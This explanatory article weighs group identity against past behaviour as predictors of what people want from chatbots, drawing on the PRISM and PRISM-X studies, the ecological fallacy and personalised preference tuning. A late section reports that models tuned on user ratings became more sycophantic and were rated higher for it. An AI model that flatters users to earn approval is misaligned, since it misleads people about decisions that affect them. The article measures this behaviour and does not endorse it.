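# Group identity or past behaviour: which better predicts what a person wants from an AI system

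## What is being predicted and how two predictors are compared

Personalisation means adapting a system to its individual user. Online shops and streaming services have long done this, and chatbots now do too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. Typically the service adds facts about the user to the instructions that the model receives before it replies. Some of those facts place the person in a social group, such as pensioners or Brazilians. Others record something the person did, such as rating a product, buying something or answering a survey question. Pollsters, marketers and computer scientists have all collected data that can be used to compare how well each kind of fact predicts what a person wants.

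A user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and start a business. The system can tell her bluntly what to do, or it can set out considerations on both sides without committing to either. It must predict which answer she would prefer, using either her age and country or the last ten ratings she gave its replies.

People differ in how they want a chatbot to behave. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries describe how a chatbot should behave and then rate live replies. Several asked for short or "blunt" replies, while many others wanted neutrality. Two years later, 530 of the same people returned for PRISM-X. Whether a reply took a clear position or hedged had no detectable effect on their ratings after controlling for length and other traits of the reply, and only a slight effect on which chatbot they ranked first.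 An average effect near zero could mean that nobody cares, or that people who like bluntness and people who dislike it cancel each other out. A system gains from telling people apart only in the second case.

### Who a person is, what a person has done

*Demographic attributes* are facts that place a person in a social group. The PRISM survey collected a typical set: age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, proficiency in English, and countries of birth and residence.

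Party, ideology and religion lie somewhere between group identity and opinion. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study that built AI stand-ins for 1,052 Americans, list political orientation with age, gender and race as part of a usual demographic profile. Unlike age, a self-description such as "conservative" summarises many of a person's views. If the question to predict is about immigration, an analyst who counts ideology as a demographic trait credits identity with the predictive power of something close to an earlier answer. Researchers disagree about how to classify ideology, and whether identity or past behaviour better predicts answers to opinion polls depends partly on that choice.

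*Behavioural history* is a record of what a person did or answered earlier. The record may include the person's earlier answer to the same question that is being predicted. Their ratings of other chatbot replies are less closely related to that question, and a personality test or a list of purchases may be only loosely related. A comparison of "identity" with "history" therefore means little unless we know which kind of history was used.

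*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used AI agents to predict attitudes to retirement, with each agent standing for one real respondent in a cross-national survey. One version of each agent had seven attributes (country, age, gender, employment status, income, education and marital status). The other had the same seven plus the respondent's answers to about 175 survey items. This design measures what a person's history adds to group identity. Other researchers start with the history and measure what identity adds. The two designs can give quite different impressions of the same people, because a person's earlier answers already contain some of the information in their age or country.

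There are also two kinds of preference to predict. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want from an AI system when asked in general. A *contextual preference* is how they rate or choose between actual replies in a conversation. PRISM recorded both. Before any chat, participants marked on a 100-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as that it is important for a model to be factual. Then they wrote their own prompts and rated up to four replies to each opening prompt, from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues avoid the economists' term "revealed preference" for these ratings because it comes with assumptions about how choices reveal what people want.

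The two measures correlate only weakly in PRISM, possibly because participants find it hard to specify what they want in the abstract, or because the conversation never touches on it. For example, someone who cares a great deal about safety may spend the session asking about recipes. Stated preferences seem durable. In PRISM-X, 92% of returning participants agreed that the description they had written two years before still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with an old description is an easier test than writing a new one. So our user may sincerely say for years that she wants blunt answers and still rate the hedged answer higher.

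### The yardsticks

A predictor can score very well on the data used to build it by memorising them. Researchers therefore test it on answers that were not used to build it, and the share it gets right is its *held-out accuracy*. When a predictor draws on a long history, withholding the target answer may not be enough, because the history may contain nearly the same question in other words. Park and colleagues tested their stand-ins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They withheld each target answer and dropped questions that overlapped in substance with other survey questions or with the two-hour interviews they had used to build some of the stand-ins.

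An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On those 150 questions, random guessing was right 35% of the time, and giving every person the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. This second figure is the *same-for-everyone baseline*. A predictor that scores 60% on these questions may reflect a lot of knowledge about survey questions and almost none about individuals.

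For numerical answers, the baseline is the average answer to the question, which researchers often leave out. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human respondents and found six that checked the models' predictions against each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the average answer would have done. Correlations computed across questions can also mislead, because average answers differ from one question to another. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful replies at 86 to 89 on average, but the importance of a chatbot sharing their values at 54. Someone who knows only those averages can predict that a given participant will score factuality above shared values, and will usually be right.

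The *retest ceiling* is the practical upper limit on a predictor's score, set by how often people's later answers match their own earlier ones. Park and colleagues asked the same people the same questions two weeks apart, and 79.5% of the answers matched. Knowledge about individuals can therefore add about 20 points, from 59.3% to 79.5%, and a predictor that scores 70% has covered roughly half of that range.

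A predictor can exceed the ceiling set by how often a person's own answers agree. Suppose a person gives her usual answer nine times in ten and a different one the tenth time. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time, but a predictor that always names her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. The ceiling also varies with the task and the time between the two measurements. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked four chatbots in one sitting, yet they ranked their highest-rated chatbot first in only 68.8% of cases.

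Despite that inconsistency, a small amount of evidence from PRISM suggests that chatbot ratings are not mostly noise. In 40 cases, different participants rated the same reply to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. In 44 cases, one participant received the same reply more than once, usually from two closely related models, and the average gap was 5.8 points. The difference is large, but the cases are few and many of the shared prompts are greetings. The repeated replies also mostly appeared side by side, so the second figure doesn't capture changes of mind from one week to the next.

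The last yardstick is the *share of variance explained*, which suits answers on a numerical scale. Variance is the average squared distance of people's answers from the mean. If a predictor has an average squared error of its own, then

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance).

Guessing the mean for everyone explains none of the variance. For a straight-line prediction, the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3, which many social scientists would consider a good result, explains 9%.

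If each answer is a stable part plus random noise that differs from one occasion to the next, the correlation between two answers to the same question equals the stable part's share of the variance. No predictor can explain more than that share, so this correlation is the retest ceiling on this measure. Ahn and colleagues measured a retest correlation of .612 over 49 questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart.

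### From the group to the member

W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* examined sociologists' habit of studying areas to learn about people. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations across the country's nine geographic divisions with correlations across individuals. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was .946 across divisions, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only .203 across individuals. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changed sign, from −.619 across divisions to +.118 across individuals. Immigrants were more often illiterate than the native-born, about 10% against 3%, but they had tended to settle where the native-born were more literate.

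This happens because the area figures give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people in each division, but not the number who are both, so many different individual patterns fit the same two totals. Robinson concluded that correlations between groups cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. Hanan Selvin named this error the *ecological fallacy* in 1958, and people now use the term more broadly for inferring something about an individual from their group's average.

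Robinson's counts of individuals also show that a large difference between groups can predict little about a particular person. In 1930, about 16% of Black Americans over the age of nine were illiterate, compared with under 3% of white Americans, a sixfold gap that followed a long history of unequal schooling. Yet the correlation between race and illiteracy was .203, so race explained only 4% of the variance. Assuming that a Black person could not read would have been wrong five times out of six.

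A statistically significant difference between groups can still be a poor predictor of what an individual wants. A significance test checks whether a difference between averages could plausibly be due to chance in sampling, and with enough respondents almost any real difference will pass. Prediction depends on how much the groups overlap, which adding respondents doesn't change. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) describes this problem in genetics, where studies found many variants significantly linked to disease that were disappointing predictors of who would fall ill, and argues that it is just as common in the social sciences.

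In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) applied Robinson's warning to people who rate online comments as toxic or harmless. Earlier work had found that average ratings differed between some groups. But once a model had learned from each rater's own ratings, adding the rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. This result still allows group attributes to serve as base rates, a first guess about someone when nothing else is known.

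### A worked example

Each person's preference for blunt or hedged answers, including that of the user in the earlier example, can be scored from 0 (hedge everything) to 100 (be blunt). Two groups of equal size might average 45 and 55, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. That spread is realistic, because PRISM participants' scores for the importance of shared values had a standard deviation of 26.

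Each group's mean is 5 points from the overall mean of 50, so the difference between groups contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. Differences within the groups contribute 25² = 625. Group membership therefore explains 25 of 650, or about 4%, and the rest is *within-group variation*. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. With 100 people in each group, the difference would already be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 10,000 in each, the difference would be 28 times its standard error, but membership would still explain about 4% of the variance.

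Now suppose the system has her earlier answer to the same question instead, and the retest correlation is 0.6, close to the figure Ahn and colleagues measured. One earlier answer explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance, which is less than the 60% ceiling because the earlier answer also contains noise. Averaging several earlier answers removes some of that noise.

| What the system has | Variance explained | Typical error, in points | Correct guess of which side of 50 she is on |
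|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her (same for everyone) | 0% | 25.5 | 50% |
| Her group | 4% | 25.0 | 58% |
| One earlier answer to the same question | 36% | 20.4 | 70% |
| Ten earlier answers to the same question | 56% | 16.9 | 77% |
| Her stable preference, without noise | 60% | 16.1 | 78% |

Knowing her group reduces the typical error by half a point. If the system already has one earlier answer from her, adding her group raises the variance explained only from 36% to just under 37%, because that answer already contains most of the information her group would provide. We would therefore expect a result like that of Orlikowski and colleagues even where the group difference is real.

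The example makes past behaviour look more predictive than it usually would be, because a chatbot seldom has a user's earlier answer to the same question. The ten ratings on file concern other replies on other subjects, and answers to other questions will explain less. Ahn and colleagues used two sets of survey data to estimate how much less. They tried to predict how far each person's answers departed from the average, using only that person's records on other matters. A standard statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the target question, explained 9% of this variation in one set and 15% in the other. A language model that had the records but no such training explained about 5%, hardly more than the invented group difference explains in the example.

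## The PRISM survey: how far identity explains what people ask and which chatbots they prefer

PRISM is one of the few datasets that record who each participant is, what they said they wanted from a chatbot and how they scored its replies. Kirk and colleagues collected it between 22 November and 22 December 2023. All 1,500 participants filled in the survey, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

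The models in PRISM, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are old, so their ranking is of little use to someone choosing a chatbot today. The link between each participant's profile and ratings still matters, and it later let Kirk and colleagues go back to some of the same people for PRISM-X.

### A survey joined to conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. In Britain and the United States, they recruited samples of about 300 people that roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar share. All participants spoke English, and the overall sample leans towards white, educated Westerners.

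Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four randomly chosen models replied to the opening message. Participants rated each reply with a slider, without seeing the recorded score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score then supplied all later replies, two at a time. Later scores therefore concern a model that the participant already liked, and the comparisons between models use only the opening round.

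Because participants wrote their own messages, the conversations are realistic, but two people rarely rated answers to the same question. Two groups may therefore score a model differently because they want different answers or because they asked different questions.

### What people ask

To find out whether different people raise different subjects, Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages by meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, such as abortion, job search and recipes. For each topic, they used a regression to predict whether a message belonged to it, based on the writer's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and the type of conversation. Each coefficient compares one group with a reference group, such as women with men, holding the other attributes constant.

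Of the 638 identity coefficients, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, while chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than people under 25, and less about relationships and jobs. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region.

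The 11% figure excludes the coefficients for conversation type. Of those 44 coefficients, 37 were significant, so an instruction to discuss something controversial shifted the subject far more reliably than any personal attribute did. The figure also counts detectable differences rather than measuring predictive power. The regressions explained 3% of the variance on average, from under 1% for questions about AI to 11% for questions about relationships. Those percentages include the contribution of conversation type, so identity alone must explain less.

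This weakness arises partly because any one topic makes up a minority of each group's messages. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and a certain topic accounts for 2% of one group's messages and 4% of the other's. The second group raises the topic twice as often, yet membership explains only 0.3% of the variance, because nearly all messages in both groups are about something else. A larger difference appears in PRISM, where about 20% of messages from non-binary participants concerned gender and LGBTQ+ issues, against 3.6% of all messages. A system that expected this topic in every message from a non-binary user would still be wrong about four times out of five.

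The regressions also cannot always show which attribute matters. Participants from the Middle East raised the Israel–Palestine conflict unusually often, but 94% of them were from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so the effects of nationality, religion and ethnicity are hard to separate.

Kirk and colleagues also identified 273 much tighter clusters of nearly identical messages, which they call neighbourhoods. They compared the mix of gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region in each with the mix in random groups of the same size. In 84% of neighbourhoods, diversity was within or above the range expected from random sampling. For instance, half of the fourteen people who asked whether God exists were religious. The more uniform neighbourhoods tended to concern local politics, with white Americans writing about gun laws, and white Britons about Brexit and Scottish independence. However, the average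 neighbourhood held fewer than four messages, and random groups that small vary so much that only a very uniform neighbourhood would differ clearly from them. Together, the neighbourhoods cover roughly one message in eight.

A more recent survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), found a similar pattern for types of use. It questioned 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and tested whether age, gender, education and political orientation predicted five kinds of use among the roughly 1,300 who used chatbots at least weekly. The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a dash marks an effect that could be due to chance.

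| Use, at least occasionally | Each extra decade of age | Men | People with a degree | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 0.78 | – | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| Planning and brainstorming | 0.82 | – | 1.45 | 0.02 |
| Personal and emotional support | 0.74 | 0.68 | – | 0.04 |
| Deep conversation | 0.84 | – | – | 0.01 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.51 | – | 0.03 |

Age matters for every kind of use, and its effect grows with the difference in age. If a 25-year-old has an even chance of using a chatbot for emotional support, an otherwise similar 65-year-old has about a 23% chance. Age is therefore useful to a system that knows nothing else about a new user. But the pseudo R², which measures how much better the predictions fit than giving everyone the same probability, never exceeds 0.04. Most weekly users are neither very young nor very old, and people of the same age differ a great deal.

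Enock and Margetts also compared these attributes with one crude measure of behaviour, whether the person used chatbots every week. This was by far the strongest predictor of trust in what chatbots say. Weekly users had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the subject, while a decade of age changed the odds by 14% at most. The comparison somewhat favours behaviour, because people who distrust chatbots have a reason not to use them, so weekly use is partly a measure of trust. An unusually high share of the participants had also tried a chatbot (93%, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC).

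### Which chatbots people prefer

The topic of a person's opening message is weak evidence of the reply they would like, since two people who ask the same question may want different answers. Kirk and colleagues point out that opening messages often leave out the writer's own view. For example, people asked what the model thinks of abortion more often than they stated that abortion is right or wrong.

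Participants' ratings differ even when the prompt and reply are the same. Three participants asked whether God exists and received the one-word answer "yes" from the same model. One gave it 71 and the other two gave it 17. The gap of 35 points between different raters of identical replies suggests that this was not unusual. Some of the gap may reflect how people use a slider, because a generous rater and a harsh one can agree on which reply is better and still give very different scores. There are also only 40 such cases, too few to show whether the disagreements follow religion, age or anything else. Kirk and colleagues do report that average scores differed very little between demographic groups.

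Similar average scores could still hide different favourites, so the researchers also ranked the models. They treated the opening round as head-to-head contests, counting a gap of less than five points as a tie. The ranking method starts at any model, picks a rival at random, and moves to the rival with a probability equal to the share of their contests that the rival won. It repeats this step many times, and a model's score is the share of time spent on that model. Because the method uses only the results of the contests, it removes most of the distortion caused by some raters scoring more generously or harshly than others.

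The chatbots' ranking varied between groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants, the smallest Llama 2 model seven places lower among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among those in Africa. The ranking also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

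These shifts are weaker evidence about groups than they look. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 people at random, the top ten models were almost tied. Each pair of models was compared only about 14 times in a sample that small, compared with about 168 times with 1,246 participants, so much of the order is due to chance. Selecting one region also shrinks the sample, so some of the shifts would have appeared in any group of that size. The groups may also have asked about different things within each type of conversation.

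Kirk and colleagues report an R² of 0.06 for a regression of scores on the style of the reply: its length, line breaks, lists, a closing question, refusals, and phrases such as "As an AI". A refusal lowered the score by about nine points, for example, and a list raised it by about seven. The regression included no facts about the rater, so its R² does not estimate how much identity explains.

### Choosing one model for everybody

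A developer often has to choose a single model for a whole population using ratings from a small panel. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with the American and British samples. They drew a panel, picked the model it rated highest on average, and checked how various groups had rated that model. Some panels were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. They repeated each draw many times to get a distribution of outcomes.

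Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the American sample, all-male panels did worse for the population than representative panels, which were at least as likely to reach any given minimum level of satisfaction. All-white panels appeared to do slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but they left non-white participants worse off.

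The make-up of a panel matters even when group membership predicts little about any one person, because averaging cancels individual differences and leaves group differences. Suppose members of group A rate model X three points higher than model Y on average, members of an equally large group B rate X three points lower than Y, and individuals vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 30. Group then explains only 1% of the variance in preference between the models and is nearly useless for guessing one person's choice. Yet a panel of 100 people from group A will select X about 84% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 will select it almost always, leaving group B with the model it likes less. Demographic data can therefore be essential for deciding whom to ask, even when it is a poor basis for deciding what to give each person.

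The experiment only roughly matches what developers do, because the panels chose among finished models, whereas developers use feedback to change how a model behaves. The samples are also too small to be representative on traits that nobody measured, and the results don't show whether groups want different answers or ask different questions.

In the American sample, participants preferred the most popular model's reply in an average of 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. Picking at random from four replies would give 25%, so there was a real shared preference, but in more than half of these conversations the participant liked another reply better.

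### What people say they want

If group membership is a weak guide to individuals, a system could ask people what they want. PRISM also allows a test of this approach. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite model on the qualities from the survey, such as factuality and safety, and rated how much each quality had influenced their choice.

The two ratings given after the conversation agreed closely, except on safety, where people could consider a model safe even if that had little to do with why they chose it. Other possible reasons for the ratings' weak link to the survey answers are that a participant wanted something none of the replies offered, or found a provocative model entertaining for an hour without wanting one in daily life. The link was also weak for factuality because nearly everyone called it very important, which left little variation for anything to correlate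 with. That can't explain the weak link for shared values, where answers ran across the whole scale. A general statement of principle, collected before the conversation, was a poor guide to what the person liked once it had begun, so information about an individual is not automatically better than information about their group.

### Whether the replies differed enough

Ratings can reveal a preference only if the replies differ in the relevant way. Someone grieving may want religious comfort, but if all four replies are secular, their ratings won't show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that PRISM has this problem. Using its opening messages, they had an automated judge pick the reply that best expressed a given value, such as tradition, and then trained models on the judge's choices. With PRISM's original replies, the trained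 models beat their untrained versions in only 50% to 65% of comparisons, where 50% means they had learned nothing. When a single model wrote four deliberately different replies to each message, the figure usually rose to between 70% and 90%.

PRISM may therefore understate how much groups differ. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that avoids this problem, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a headline or a travel plan, and chose among four replies. One was a model's default answer, and the other three were selected by hand, usually to lie along one of two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Both separate countries well in the World Values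 Survey, the international study of attitudes from which political scientists derived them.

The two scales did not separate countries here. People within each country spread widely along both, and the five distributions looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were ordinary and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey has questions about God, abortion and national pride. If so, a system that adjusted its travel advice to known differences between Brazilian and French attitudes would be using a real group difference that has little bearing on what people want from travel advice.

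The main results leave out every case in which a person chose the default answer. People did that 61% of the time in the United States but only 35% of the time in India, so the results omit a sizeable difference between countries and rest on few choices per person. If the requests divided evenly between the two scales, a typical American's position on each rests on about three choices. Someone picking at random three times would typically land a quarter of the scale away from the middle. Some of the variation within countries must therefore be noise, and the survey has no repeat measurements to show how much.

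Zhang and colleagues later built Community Alignment, a dataset better suited to that question. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and most of the replies were written to differ in the values they express. The typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 shared prompts. Researchers can use the repeated choices to check whether a person's preferences stay the same from one conversation to the next, and the shared prompts to compare people who saw the same replies.

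## PRISM-X: models tuned to individuals and tested on the same people

PRISM-X tested whether a model can learn people's preferences from their past choices and write replies those same people like better. A record of someone's choices may show that her preferences are stable, but not that a model can do this. In September 2025, the 530 people who returned from the PRISM survey by Kirk and colleagues judged four models without knowing which was which.

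| Model | Tuned on PRISM ratings? | Information about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | No | None |
| Pooled | Yes, on everyone's | None |
| Individual | Yes, on everyone's | A numerical code learned from the person's own ratings |
| Prompted | No | A text profile: either demographics alone, or demographics plus the person's own account of how an AI should behave and a summary of their past choices |

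Comparing the individual and pooled models shows how much a person's history adds to a baseline that is the same for everyone, while comparing the two profiles shows how much it adds to demographics. The researchers didn't tune a model to demographic groups, so the experiment doesn't compare identity and history with each in its strongest form.

Each participant held four conversations, one of each of PRISM's three types and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote an opening message, saw four models' replies side by side in random order and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

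### How a model learns one person's preferences

The training method comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). It extends direct preference optimisation, a common way to tune a model on pairs of replies. The ordinary version makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without considering who made the choice. The personalised version works through each comparison as follows.

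1. The program takes a message, the preferred reply, the rejected reply and the participant's identifier.
2. It puts the participant's code in front of the message. The code consists of ten lists of numbers, which take the place of ten words but correspond to no real ones.
3. It calculates a margin, which is how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred reply since the starting model, on a logarithmic scale.
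4. It calculates the margin again with a generic code that is the same for everybody.
5. It adjusts the model and the codes to reduce the loss:

loss = −α · log σ(margin with own code) − (1 − α) · log σ(margin with generic code)

The function σ turns a margin into the model's predicted probability that the participant would prefer the reply she did prefer. A margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The weight α sets how much the personal prediction counts relative to the generic one, and the PRISM-X researchers weighted the two equally. If a participant's own code gives 88% and the generic code gives 50%, training pushes harder on the generic prediction, because it has more room to improve.

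In PRISM-X, each personal code was a weighted mix of ten patterns shared by all participants. Most people had supplied only about six conversations, too few to learn a code from scratch. However, a mix can't represent a taste that none of the ten patterns captures.

Li and colleagues show that ordinary tuning pools people's preferences. If 70 of 100 people who saw the same two replies preferred the first, the fitted model predicts a 70% preference for it from everybody, including the 30 who disagreed. To check that their personalised method does better, they took the ten workers who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts, and relabelled the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The personalised model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones, the shortest possible output, for the three. This shows that the method can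 learn opposite tastes when they are perfectly consistent and the data are plentiful, but PRISM has little data on each person.

### What the participants preferred

Participants liked both tuned models better than the generic one, and liked the prompted model least.

| Model | Chosen from the first reply | Average length of first reply, in characters | Rating compared with generic | The same, adjusted for length |
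|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 355 | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 355 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 262 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

The pooled model, which had no information about the user, achieved three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. The individual model was rated 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. By comparison, ratings varied by about 22 points after accounting for the model, the subject and how generous the rater was in general. In the rankings, the individual model had an estimated 51% chance of beating the pooled one (95% interval 49% to 53%).

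Even the gap of 1.46 points depends on how technical failures are handled. They affected about 7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. A model scored about 56 points lower when an error message replaced its first reply, so the researchers adjusted for errors statistically. In their appendix, they also estimate the gap with failures excluded. It is 0.9 points without the failed conversations, 0.7 without any trial that contained a failure, and 0.4 without any participant who encountered one. With a standard error of about 0.7, none of these estimates is clearly different from zero.

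Length also complicates the comparison, because the tuned models wrote more, even though the researchers told all the models to keep to about 50 words. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Adjusting for length removes about two-fifths of each tuned model's difference from the generic one and halves the gap between the individual and pooled models. After the adjustment, those two have identical odds of being ranked first. The adjustment may go too far, because a liking for fuller answers is a real preference that a model can learn.

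The individual model keeps an advantage over the generic one after the adjustment, which the researchers take as a sign that personalisation does more than lengthen replies. But that comparison mixes the effect of the personal code with the effect of pooled tuning. Their best evidence is the first-reply choice, where the adjustment removes the pooled model's advantage and leaves the individual model with a small one of borderline statistical significance.

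### Demographics and history in the prompt

The researchers describe the differences between prompting conditions as minimal, although the average rating was 52 for the demographic profile and 59 for the profile that added past preferences. In their appendix, they estimate the benefit of the fuller profile at 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 points better to 1.9 points worse.

The discrepancy probably arises because the researchers also varied the size of the model. Participants rated the prompted model six points lower when it had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than when it had 8 billion. The appendix estimates imply a rating of about 51 for the demographic profile on the larger model and 58 for the fuller profile on the smaller one. The figures of 52 and 59 may therefore come from these two combinations, in which case model size accounts for most of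 the gap. Each participant also saw only one kind of profile, so the comparison between profiles is less precise than the comparisons between the four models.

Neither profile did better than no profile. Much of the prompted model's deficit comes from its short replies, and adjusting for length removes the deficit in first choices and rankings. Still, nothing suggests that the profiles made the replies more suitable. The researchers had not optimised their prompts, and they expect larger commercial models to make better use of a profile.

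Participants also said which replies seemed most personalised. They picked the pooled model, which had no information about them, more often than the prompted model, which had a profile. In 79% of trials, the reply that seemed most personalised was the one they liked best. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is adapting to them.

Asking a model to choose between existing replies avoids the problem of length, because the profile can't change the replies. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, had Llama models predict which of two replies a PRISM participant had preferred. They kept only pairs on which five automated judges disagreed, which removes many cases where one reply is plainly better. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would score 50%.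 Each figure has a margin of about 1.2 points.

| Information in the prompt | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographics | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Notes about the user from earlier conversations | 50.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Selected examples of the user's earlier choices | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |

Demographics clearly helped only the smallest model. The largest model gained 3.4 points from examples of earlier choices, but nothing from notes. Summarizing a person's history may remove useful details, which could also explain why the fuller profile helped so little in PRISM-X.

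### Two explanations for the small individual gain

The simplest explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, so a person's history adds little once a model has learned these shared preferences. On average, participants in PRISM-X strongly favoured some qualities, most of all specific answers over platitudes. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a model tuned on pooled data to score replies predicts about 63% of choices in a part of PRISM selected for personalisation. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, three existing methods that learn from each user's choices reached between 54% and 58%. The test sets may differ somewhat, but general tuning seems to have helped more than learning from each user's choices.

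However, the 35-point gap between PRISM participants who rated identical replies is hard to explain if everyone has the same taste, even allowing for some people rating more generously than others.

The PRISM-X researchers also suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to individuals through what they write. Li and colleagues describe a vote among people who saw the same message and replies, whereas PRISM participants wrote their own messages. If someone mentions her church while asking about a family quarrel, a pooled model can give the sort of answer that people who write such messages tended to like. The returning participants may also have raised the same subjects in the same style as before. If so, individual differences matter a great deal, but the code duplicates information already in the message.

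The results by type of conversation are a weak test of whether the pooled model depends on having learned what people who raise a subject like to hear. If it does, it might fall further behind on emotional wellbeing, which wasn't one of the original conversation types. The appendix estimates imply that the individual model was 1.6 points ahead on emotional wellbeing, close to the average. It was 1.8 points ahead on values, 2.7 ahead on controversial subjects, and 0.3 behind when people could talk about anything. Perhaps personal codes help most where people disagree most, but each of these gaps has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the pattern could easily be chance.

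A better test would give many people the same opening message, so that its wording carries no information about who they are. If personal codes helped much more in that setting, that would support the second explanation. The shared prompts in Community Alignment would allow a similar test.

The model also had little history for each person, which qualifies both explanations. Half a dozen conversations from two years earlier, reduced to a mix of ten patterns, may miss much of what a service could learn from daily use. But whichever explanation is right, a developer who has only a few old ratings from each user can get most of the benefit by tuning on everyone's ratings.

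### Tuning also increased flattery

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement, unearned praise and avoidance of disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two tuned models scored 0.5 points higher than the two untuned ones. They also scored 0.6 points higher on acting like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.5 points higher on specificity.

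Participants gave higher ratings for all three. With length and the other traits held constant, a one-point rise in sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and a one-point rise in specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. Based on these estimates, sycophancy accounts for about one point of the tuned models' advantage and specificity for about two. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the traits separately.

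A higher rating therefore doesn't prove that a reply was better for the person. The woman deciding whether to leave her job may well prefer a reply that praises her plan, and she rates it within minutes, long before she learns whether the plan was sound. Personalisation could make this worse if the model learned which users respond best to praise. In PRISM-X, the individual model had the highest average sycophancy score of the four models, although the clear difference was between tuned and untuned models.

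### Which methods users accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a chatbot from 0 to 100 on usefulness, comfort and whether they would keep control. The researchers called two methods active, because the user deliberately supplies a preference, and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74.2 and the passive ones 52.5.

| Source of information | Type | Usefulness | Control | Comfort | Average |
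|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | Active | 77 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Ratings of replies | Active | 74 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 71 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 64 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 56 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 41 | 34 | 32 | 36 |

Psychological and physical monitoring lower the average score for passive sources. Chat history and demographics both score above the midpoint, only three points apart, so participants did not strongly prefer behaviour to identity as a source. They expected chat history to be more useful than demographics but felt it gave them no more control. Ratings of replies, which are also behavioural history, score well above chat history. Participants seem to care more about whether they knowingly give the information than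 about whether it concerns their group or their past.

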